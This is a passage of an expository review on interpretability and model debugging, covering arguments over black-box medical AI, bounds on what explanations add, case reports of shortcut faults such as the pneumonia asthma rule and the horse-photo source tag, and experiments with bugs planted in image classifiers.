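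Companies have a further reason to avoid readable models, since it is hard to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal of hers would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least replace general claims about a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with figures for each use.

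### Trusting a system because it works

Other researchers think good test results can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, and aspirin is the standard example. According to the systematic review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, some scholars conclude from such cases that opaque AI is not radically different from the rest of medicine. One participant in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, said a good randomised trial would be enough, as it would be for a new heart drug.

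Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base a similar position on a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this has four parts:

- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
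- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how someone built it
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts.

An AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses could earn a doctor's trust in this way without showing how it reached a dose.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency, which they define as a second algorithm that reveals the workings of the first, can't provide the same justification. The second algorithm may be just as opaque, and the user then needs a reason to believe its heat map or decision tree. This is a good objection to post hoc explanation, and Rudin would agree with most of it. It doesn't apply to a rule list that makes the decisions itself, because there is no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma say little against interpretable models beyond asking whether building them would defeat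 the purpose of having AI.

Their position on transparency also shifts. They first say that reliabilism does not require it, but later add it to the indicators of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". They don't say how reliabilism and transparency should combine. They also note that the same system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another, as happened with Watson for Oncology in New York and Copenhagen. The factory's model B had a good record too, until the lamp changed. A reliabilist can answer that the factory should have tested again under the new lamp, but that requires someone to notice that conditions have changed. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply to Durán and Jongsma in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including that black boxes make bias harder to detect.

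*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are too unreliable or superficial to support decisions about individual patients, and recommends thorough validation instead. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* adds that LIME and similar methods do not establish causes, and that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

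These arguments concern whether a doctor may rely on a system, but a developer who has to repair one is in a different position. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanation methods can help developers troubleshoot and audit a model as a whole. Durán and Jongsma do not discuss debugging, though they give transparency a role in establishing reliability. London's comparison with drugs does not settle whether developers need explanations. A doctor can prescribe aspirin without knowing how it works, but a chemist trying to make a drug that relieves pain without harming the stomach would want to know.

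### The value of an explanation to a developer

If explanations are for developers, one can judge them by how much they improve the developers' work. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this idea into a measurement. They describe a decision by the actions available, the unknown state of the world, and a utility $u(a, s)$ that scores action $a$ in state $s$. A signal $V$ is anything the decision-maker sees before acting. The best expected score that anyone could reach with it is

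$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big]$$

The value of the signal is $R_V$ minus the best score without any signal.

One of their examples is debugging. The developer's action is to choose a repaired model, the unknown state is the set of correct labels for new test examples, and the utility is the share of those examples that the repaired model gets right. On this account, a heat map that leads the factory to discard model B is worth the resulting gain in accuracy, while a map that doesn't change the developer's choice has no value, even if it is beautiful and accurate.

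Guo and colleagues then prove a surprising result. If an explanation is a function of the input $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$, it adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Anyone with unlimited ability to calculate could work out what the explanation, $Z$, implies about the correct answer, so explanations can help only because real people miss things or can't process everything in front of them.

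The result applies less to debugging than to other decisions, because the ideal decision-maker knows how inputs, labels and explanations relate in the setting where the model will work. In the factory, that person would already know that the lamp is unrelated to cracks, and could write a correct model from scratch. Debugging is hard because developers lack this knowledge. The useful quantity for them is the behavioural value, Guo and colleagues' term for the difference in average score between people who receive the explanation and people who don't. To measure it for debugging, a researcher would give explanations to a random half of a group of developers and compare the two halves' repaired models on new data.

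Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of two older studies shows why such comparisons need good controls. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heat maps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the explanation's content. In the other study, on the sentiment of product reviews, no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. Guo and colleagues attribute this to explanations that told people little they hadn't already worked out.

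A signal can also hold useful information that its reader fails to use. Guo and colleagues trained two language models, only one of them on toxic comments. A third model, standing in for a person, had to identify which was which using sparse-autoencoder features. Three features held almost all the relevant information, but showing them to the third model raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

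### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit that applies however well the reader uses the signal. Imagine an auditor who has to predict a model's yes-or-no output $Y$ on a new input $X$. She has a record $D$ of earlier questions and answers, and perhaps the model's own verbal explanation $V$. A white-box method then gives her an extra signal $W$, such as a set of gradients. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

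$$0 \leq \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)$ measures how much information $W$ adds about the output beyond what the auditor already has. The unit here is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

In the proof, the best predictor chooses whichever answer is more likely, so a new signal improves accuracy only if it changes the probability of "yes". The average gain cannot exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits this average change to the square root of half the information.

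If a white-box signal adds 0.02 nats of information, accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. If it adds none, accuracy can't rise. Doubling the limit takes four times as much information, because the limit grows with the square root of the information. Above 0.5 nats, the limit exceeds 50 points and is no longer useful, because guessing the likelier answer is already right at least half the time and so accuracy can't rise by more than 50 points anyway.

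The actual gain in accuracy can be far below the bound. Suppose the auditor thinks "yes" is 70 percent likely, and the signal moves her estimate to 60 or 80 percent with equal probability. The signal adds about 0.024 nats, so the bound allows a gain of up to 11 points. But she answers "yes" either way, so her accuracy doesn't change.

The factory example shows what the bound means for inspection. Suppose an auditor knows that the factory uses model A or model B, with equal chances, and has seen only the original photographs. For a cracked part under the ordinary lamp, she can only guess the model's output. Reading the formula would raise her accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. But if she can first run the model on one such photograph, she can tell from the output which model it is, and the formula adds nothing. A white-box method is therefore most useful when an auditor can't run the model on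 the right inputs, or doesn't know which inputs those are.

Zhong and colleagues use the bound to warn that a white-box tool can appear to help when better questions to the model would have worked as well. They designed their experiments to distinguish the tool's contribution from what better questions could achieve. The bound applies to predicting what a model will do, which helps with noticing and locating a bug. It does not limit how much an explanation might help someone choose a repair.

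### Diagnoses that a test could refute

A developer planning a repair needs a diagnosis she can check. Lee and colleagues ask that it be falsifiable, meaning that some test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. "The network pays attention to the lighting" is too vague to falsify. Suppose the factory's model is now a neural network, and a developer claims that one internal feature makes it treat brightly lit parts as cracked. If she is right, then with that feature switched off, the network will stop rejecting sound parts under the bright lamp but will still reject cracked ones.

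Each of the three problems that Lee and colleagues find with internal features would spoil this repair in a different way. If the feature is non-specific, switching it off might also make the network miss rust. If its effect is inconsistent, a repair that passes tests on photographs of bolts may fail on hinges. If another feature appears to have the same effect, the diagnosis is underdetermined, and she might remove one route to the shortcut but leave another.

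To avoid these failures, Lee and colleagues want anyone diagnosing a bug to identify a stable part of the model, predict what changing it will do, and define success in advance. Even a reproducible result may not be enough. In their translation example, both interpretations of the neuron fit every sentence in the training data, so the only way to tell which should guide a repair is to test their different predictions on unfamiliar sentences. The factory's developer would likewise have to test her repair on photographs in which the lamp and the crack point to different answers.

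## Case reports of faults found by inspecting a model

The factory and its lamp are fictional, but researchers have reported similar faults in real models. How much such a report proves depends on what first made someone suspicious, what the explanation added, and whether ordinary testing would have found the fault anyway.

### A model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk. This is medically wrong, but it described the data correctly. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed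 the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers presumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else in the networks might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment.

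Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is its log odds. $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a few chosen pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and a person can read each pair's term as a small heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, learned from 9,847 patients.

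On 4,352 other patients, the readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. The readable model's gain of 0.014 over logistic regression was most of the gain of about 0.02 that neural networks had achieved on this dataset in the 1990s.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the pattern was in a single term that anyone could see and change. As an illustration, suppose the baseline is −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent, and one patient in ten has asthma. The asthma term is −0.45 for those patients and +0.05 for everyone else, so it averages zero. One patient's age adds 0.30, her breathing rate adds 0.50, and her other features add nothing.

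| Version of the model | Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, if she has asthma | −0.45 | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Original, if she doesn't | +0.05 | −1.35 | 20.6% |
| Term deleted, with or without asthma | 0 | −1.40 | 19.8% |
| Term redrawn by hand, if she has asthma | +0.45 | −0.95 | 27.9% |

If the hospital admits anyone with a risk above 15 percent, it would send this patient home under the original model if she has asthma, but admit her after either edit. The baseline and the other 55 terms stay unchanged, although the editor should check that asthma doesn't appear in any of the pairwise terms. If the editor instead dropped the asthma feature and retrained the model, a correlated feature such as wheezing could take over part of the pattern.

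The data can't show whether the right score for asthma is 0, +0.45 or something else, because they contain little evidence of how patients with asthma fare without intensive care, so somebody with medical knowledge has to choose the score. A test set from the same hospitals can't confirm the choice either, and the edited model may well do slightly worse on it.

For the same reason, ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault. A developer who checked the predictions for patients with asthma would have found them accurate, and so would a team at any other hospital that treats these patients the same way. The pneumonia model is therefore a very strong case for inspection. It is a weaker case for readable models in particular, because a simple post hoc explanation of a black-box model would also have shown the effect of asthma. A developer could have changed each of the 46 features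 in turn and recorded how the predictions changed.

The graphs also showed problems that no one had noticed in the earlier project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every rate in that range as 0, for normal.

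### Editing the curves by hand

Wang, Kale and colleagues built an editor called GAM Changer so that doctors could repair such models without writing code (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or remove its effect. The editor immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the people the edit affects, and shows which other features those people share. The user can undo any change.

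The team, which included two doctors, tried the editor on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma and raised the curve for age after 100, where the predicted risk had dropped sharply to about that of someone 30 years younger. Raising the age curve reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in their sample of 5,000, which came from the training data. Only 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, were old enough for this edit to affect them, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether it was a good one.

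Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The doctor suspected that colleagues had delayed treatment to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip in case it led someone to overlook a sick child. The team also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though most such readings were probably measurement errors, because they preferred a false alarm to a missed case. They expected a large hospital to adapt the edited model for use, but they report no results for patients.

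An odd curve in a model is not always a bug. Caruana and colleagues had noticed that predicted pneumonia risk jumped at about age 86, and suggested that this could be an artefact of the model or could reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. Wang and colleagues didn't determine the cause, but they smoothed out the jump so that patients slightly younger than 86 wouldn't miss care. Such an edit depends on a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and another team could reasonably judge differently.

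Seven data scientists who tried the editor on a lending model disagreed about whether to change one pattern. The predicted chance of repaying a loan rose as an applicant's debts went from 0 to 3 percent of income. Five thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the low scores anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked a finance expert first. All seven gave the editor the top rating for enjoyment, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the edits improved the model.

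### A source tag in the corner of the picture

Tagged horse photographs caused a real fault in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared this classifier, which used an older technique, with a neural network. Both had excellent test scores. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.)

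The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a white-box method that passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The pixel scores $R_p$ add up to the output:

$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

The neural network's highest scores fell on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost ten years.

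A heat map shows only which part of a picture matters, so the team tested the diagnosis by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture made the older classifier's evidence for a horse much weaker but hardly changed the neural network's output. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These results support the diagnosis even for a reader who distrusts the heat map.

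No wrong answer had prompted the search, so the researchers used the explanation both to discover the fault and to locate it. Anyone who scrolled through the horse pictures could have seen the tag, which makes it hard to accept Lapuschkin and colleagues' argument that it would probably still be unknown without methods like theirs. Testing the classifier on horse pictures from another source might also have lowered its score, but the lower score wouldn't have shown that the tag was the cause.

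The same study describes a fault that the researchers at first missed, and such misses are rarely published. They had looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing that the neural network also took a shortcut. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software fills in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers found this only when they used a program to group heat maps with similar patterns. Changing how the software filled the borders then strongly affected the network's output.

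### When a bad score comes first

In other cases, a failed test revealed the fault and explanations helped to find its cause. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, reports that they were suspicious from the start because of how the groups had assembled their data. All the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources also separated positive X-rays from negative ones.

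DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their models did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers measured performance by AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5, so "half" probably refers to the lead over guessing, as in a fall from 1.0 to 0.75. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others also produced a large fall. Using simpler models didn't help, and neither did counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so shortcuts were the most likely cause.

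Heat maps then suggested what the shortcuts were. They often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, along with arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but it also added or removed the letters and altered the brightness of the borders.

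To check whether the letters affected the model's predictions, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. A rise of 13.85 would raise a predicted probability of 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent, though the figures come from a single pair of images.

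Testing on external data revealed this fault before any heat map did. But DeGrave and colleagues show that external data can also make a model look better than it is, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. The position of the patient's body, for example, differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. A model that relies on position could therefore classify some of the Spanish images correctly without detecting the disease. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

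The study supports the first conclusion better than the second. The researchers used the explanations to identify the shortcuts, but they did not build a repaired model, and their main advice is to collect better data. Finding the shortcuts also took a lot of work. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only after one looks at many.

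In *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model*, Christoph Molnar describes his entry in a contest to forecast water flow at 26 places in the western United States. The model had to make forecasts on several dates between January and July, and the later ones should have been better because more information was available by then. But after Molnar added weather features, the loss rose sharply on the last date.

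He then measured the permutation importance of each feature for that date alone:

$$\text{importance}_j = \text{loss with the values of feature } j \text{ shuffled} - \text{normal loss}$$

Shuffling a feature's values breaks their link to the correct answer, so the loss should rise if the model relies on that feature. Every weather feature had an importance of zero. Molnar had accidentally left all the weather values for that date blank, and shuffling a column of blanks changes nothing. His software accepts missing values, so it trained the model without raising an error. The importance scores saved him from guessing where to look. He admits that he could also have found the mistake by counting missing values for each date, but he says this check is obvious only in hindsight.

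### Shortcuts in models that others build on

Many developers now start from a pretrained model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and train a small classifier on those numbers. A shortcut in the pretrained model can spread to every classifier that uses it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in pretrained models that learn without labels for the final task, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

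A COVID-19 classifier trained on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, was 88.6 percent accurate when positive and negative cases were weighted equally. On the more varied of its two sources of X-rays, however, its accuracy was only 75.2 percent, and it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative test images. That 40 percent error rate is uncertain because the sample is so small.

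The researchers then used a version of relevance propagation that shows which parts of two images make their representations similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on both. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down the errors by source had already revealed a problem, but this requires knowing where each image came from. A developer could have used the explanation without that information and before training any classifier.

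Their other main case is a detector of factory defects. It gives each picture $x$ a score based on its distance from pictures $u_j$ of sound products, with most weight on the nearest ones:

$$\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2 = \sum_i (x_i - u_{j,i})^2$$

The distance is a sum over every pixel, so fine grain across the picture can make it large even when the product is perfect. The explanation showed that the detector responded to the defects, but that much of its scores came from fine grain in the background.

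The team therefore tested the detector with a better method of shrinking the pictures, one that smooths out fine grain. Although the picture quality had improved, the detector's scores fell for all the pictures, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The team fixed this by blurring every picture slightly before scoring it, which raised the F1 score to 0.93.

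Of these cases, the defect detector comes closest to full debugging. The researchers used the explanation to choose a test that exposed a failure, and their diagnosis led them to a repair that worked. But they checked the repair only against the change that had revealed the fault, and they used only five of the dataset's 15 kinds of product, chosen because the detector did well on them. A factory that changed its cameras or lighting would need a new test.

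It can be unclear whether a model that classifies brain scans has a fault. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to separate scans of Alzheimer's patients from scans of healthy people. Erasing the skull from the scans, a common preparation step, raised accuracy from 71 to 82 percent. Accuracy stayed at 82 percent when the team also reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removes nearly all the texture of the brain tissue. In heat maps, much of the relevance fell on the outline of the brain, which becomes prominent once the skull is gone.

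Tinauer and colleagues call the networks' reliance on the brain's outline a shortcut, but Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline may carry real information about the disease. A heat map that highlights the outline can't show whether the network responds to shrinkage or to traces left by the software that removed the skull from the scan. The test with black-and-white scans used no explanation method, and it is better evidence than the heat maps that the networks hardly needed texture.

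### Faults found without explanations

Other researchers have exposed shortcuts just by removing the part of the input that ought to matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites two examples. Some COVID-19 classifiers worked equally well after researchers covered the lungs in the X-rays. Another classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 percent accuracy from only the silent parts of voice recordings, presumably because the recording conditions differed between patients and healthy speakers. Covering the horses in the PASCAL pictures would probably also have exposed the classifier's reliance on the source tag.

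A team can also test its data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each learn to recognise one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness of an X-ray. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also describes a way to screen X-rays before training, which picks out a subset for people to review.

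Each of these checks, like the extra photograph in the factory, depends on someone first suspecting the right thing. A network trained to recognise sharpness won't detect a letter in the corner. But covering the lungs gives a clear result, whereas a heat map needs a further test before anyone should believe it.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Case reports show that an explanation can help someone find a real fault, but they don't show how often it does. A team has little to publish if it studies heat maps and misses a fault, or if it investigates a suspicious bright patch and finds nothing wrong. If 100 teams inspected faulty models and 10 found the fault, readers might hear only about those 10. The blue borders in the aeroplane pictures are on record only because the researchers who missed them later found them with a better tool. Accounts of faults in deployed language models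 also leave out failed searches.

The reports also have no comparison group, such as a second team that looked for the same fault without explanations. Whether ordinary testing would have found the source tag or the X-ray letters is therefore a guess.

The people who inspected these models were also unusually well qualified. Caruana had helped develop the additive models he inspected and also worked on GAM Changer. Janizek and Lee helped create the heat-map method they used on the X-rays, and Molnar wrote a textbook on interpretability. Three of the researchers behind the horse study also worked on the study of pretrained models. An ordinary developer with the same tools might find fewer faults. To measure the difference, experimenters need models whose faults they already know, and the simplest way to get such models is to plant the faults themselves.

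## Experiments with bugs planted in classifiers

An experimenter who plants the bugs can count those that an explanation method misses as well as those it finds. She might paste a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a young child, train a network to sort X-rays by age group, and check that it relies on the tag. She also trains a second network, without the bug, on the original X-rays. Then she applies the method to both networks and compares the explanations.

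A tester needs a network without the planted bug to detect false alarms. Some heat maps may highlight a tag whatever the network has learned, because the tag is a small object with sharp edges. A bright patch over the tag is therefore evidence of a bug only if it is missing from the bug-free network's map.

The experiments below date from 2017 to 2023 and mostly used image classifiers. In newer work, researchers plant hidden behaviours in language models. Several of the experiments below compare heat maps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0.

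### Which bugs the heat maps revealed

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 feature-attribution methods on four bugs. They sorted the bugs into data, model and test-time input bugs, the three categories Adebayo later used in his thesis.

To plant a spurious correlation, the researchers put every bird in a training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97 percent accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned to classify by background. The researchers then compared each explanation method's heat maps with an ideal one that gave all the weight to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient standard, but that standard used each method's own map of the bare background, so it partly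 measured the method's consistency with itself. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the lenient standard and 0.075 on the strict one.

Heat maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training images, then compared an image's map under the wrong label with its map under the right one. The two maps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A likely reason is that in a picture of a dog, the dog is the part that matters, whether the label is "dog" or "bird".

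To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Simple gradient maps from these networks had similarity scores of 0.57 to 0.70 with the map from a network trained on clothing. Yet the networks ranked the pixels by importance in almost unrelated orders. A person who saw the outline of a shirt in the map could easily conclude that the network was working properly.

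### Why some maps ignore the upper layers

The remaining bug imitated a coding error that resets part of a trained network. The researchers replaced the network's parameters with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. Accuracy collapses, so the fault can be noticed without a heat map, but the test shows whether a map depends on the broken part of the network. The maps from guided backpropagation, PatternNet and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed when the upper layers became random.

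These methods pass a list of scores $r$ down from the output. Each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix, so the final map is

$$m = A_1 A_2 \cdots A_L\, r$$

where $A_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input and $A_L$ to the layer nearest the output. In an ordinary gradient, the matrices contain positive and negative numbers that can cancel each other. The affected methods add up mainly positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that the product of the matrices then approaches a matrix of rank one, which means that it has the form $uv^\top$ for two fixed lists of numbers $u$ and $v$. The map becomes

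$$m \approx u\,(v^\top r)$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so it can change the map's brightness but not its pattern $u$, which comes almost entirely from the lower layers.

A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that each of four layers multiplies two scores by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Starting scores of (1, 0) become (41, 40), and (0, 1) become (40, 41). The two maps would look the same, even though the scores at the top were opposites. A developer who used such a method to investigate a fault in the upper layers would learn almost nothing about those layers.

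### What the first group of testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80 percent had some experience with machine learning. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

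Participants firmly rejected models trained on random labels, models with a reset top layer, and a sound model tested on breeds absent from its training data. They overwhelmingly cited wrong breed predictions as their reason, rather than odd-looking heat maps.

The model with a spurious correlation was a better test of the maps, because its predictions were presumably mostly right. Each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, in both the training and test pictures. With plain gradient maps, participants gave the faulty model an average rating of 2.35, compared with 3.88 for the sound model. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, the ratings were 1.98 and 3.77. But with integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank picture and the real one, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one, at 3.05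 and 2.81.

The researchers conclude that people failed to identify defective models using the maps. This conclusion is too strong for the model with the spurious correlation, where most participants said that the map did not highlight what they expected. However, every participant saw heat maps, so we can't tell from the study how much the maps helped. Participants might have become suspicious just from seeing a row of pictures of beagles in canyons.

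A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the study, also noted that participants could give only one reason for each rating. A wrong breed name is more obvious than an odd map, so people who used both would probably have given the name as their reason. The researchers say that participants might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

Another reviewer called the categories of bug "neither sound nor complete". They leave out faults that enter when a network first trains on a badly chosen collection of unlabelled data, and it is unclear whether the data or the model is at fault when a tiny, deliberate change to an input fools a network. In the published version, Adebayo and colleagues concede that the categories cover only standard supervised learning and may not fit bugs with several causes. This narrower claim answers the charge of incompleteness. The omission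 still matters in practice because the shortcuts that Kauffmann and colleagues later found in pretrained models are bugs of the kind the reviewer described.

### When the tester does not know what to look for

In the birds-and-dogs experiment, the researchers knew to check the background. A developer with a new model usually doesn't know what to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore separated these two situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs, then measured three things. The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

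| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Faulty network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | Faulty and sound networks, both on tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation was the best method for confirming that a network relied on a tag the tester already suspected, but its maps for faulty and sound networks were also the most similar. All the methods tended to highlight the tag even in networks that did not rely on it. None reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

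The figure of 0.37 for gradient maps on untagged X-rays is harder to interpret. It means that the faulty and sound networks produced rather different maps, but two sound networks might also produce different maps. Because an untagged X-ray has no tag for a map to highlight, a developer could see an unusual pattern without learning what was wrong.

The study tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but only if the user thought to define "tag" or "stripes" as a concept. The other ranks the training images by their influence on an output. It worked only if the tester chose an input that contained the planted signal.

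In a second study of people, with 200 participants, the researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. This time some participants saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
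|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, and that only TCAV worked with one. They counted a method as working only if participants rejected the faulty model, and a neutral rating of 3 did not meet that standard. By a weaker standard, SmoothGrad and TCAV had some effect even without a warning, because they lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so the images only made them more doubtful of both.

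The difference between known and unknown signals largely decides how useful these methods are. A developer who already suspects the tag can paste it onto untagged X-rays and see whether the answers change. The researchers used this very test to confirm that their faulty networks were faulty. If the planted signal $c$ goes with class $j$, their spurious score is

$$\Pr\big[\,f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

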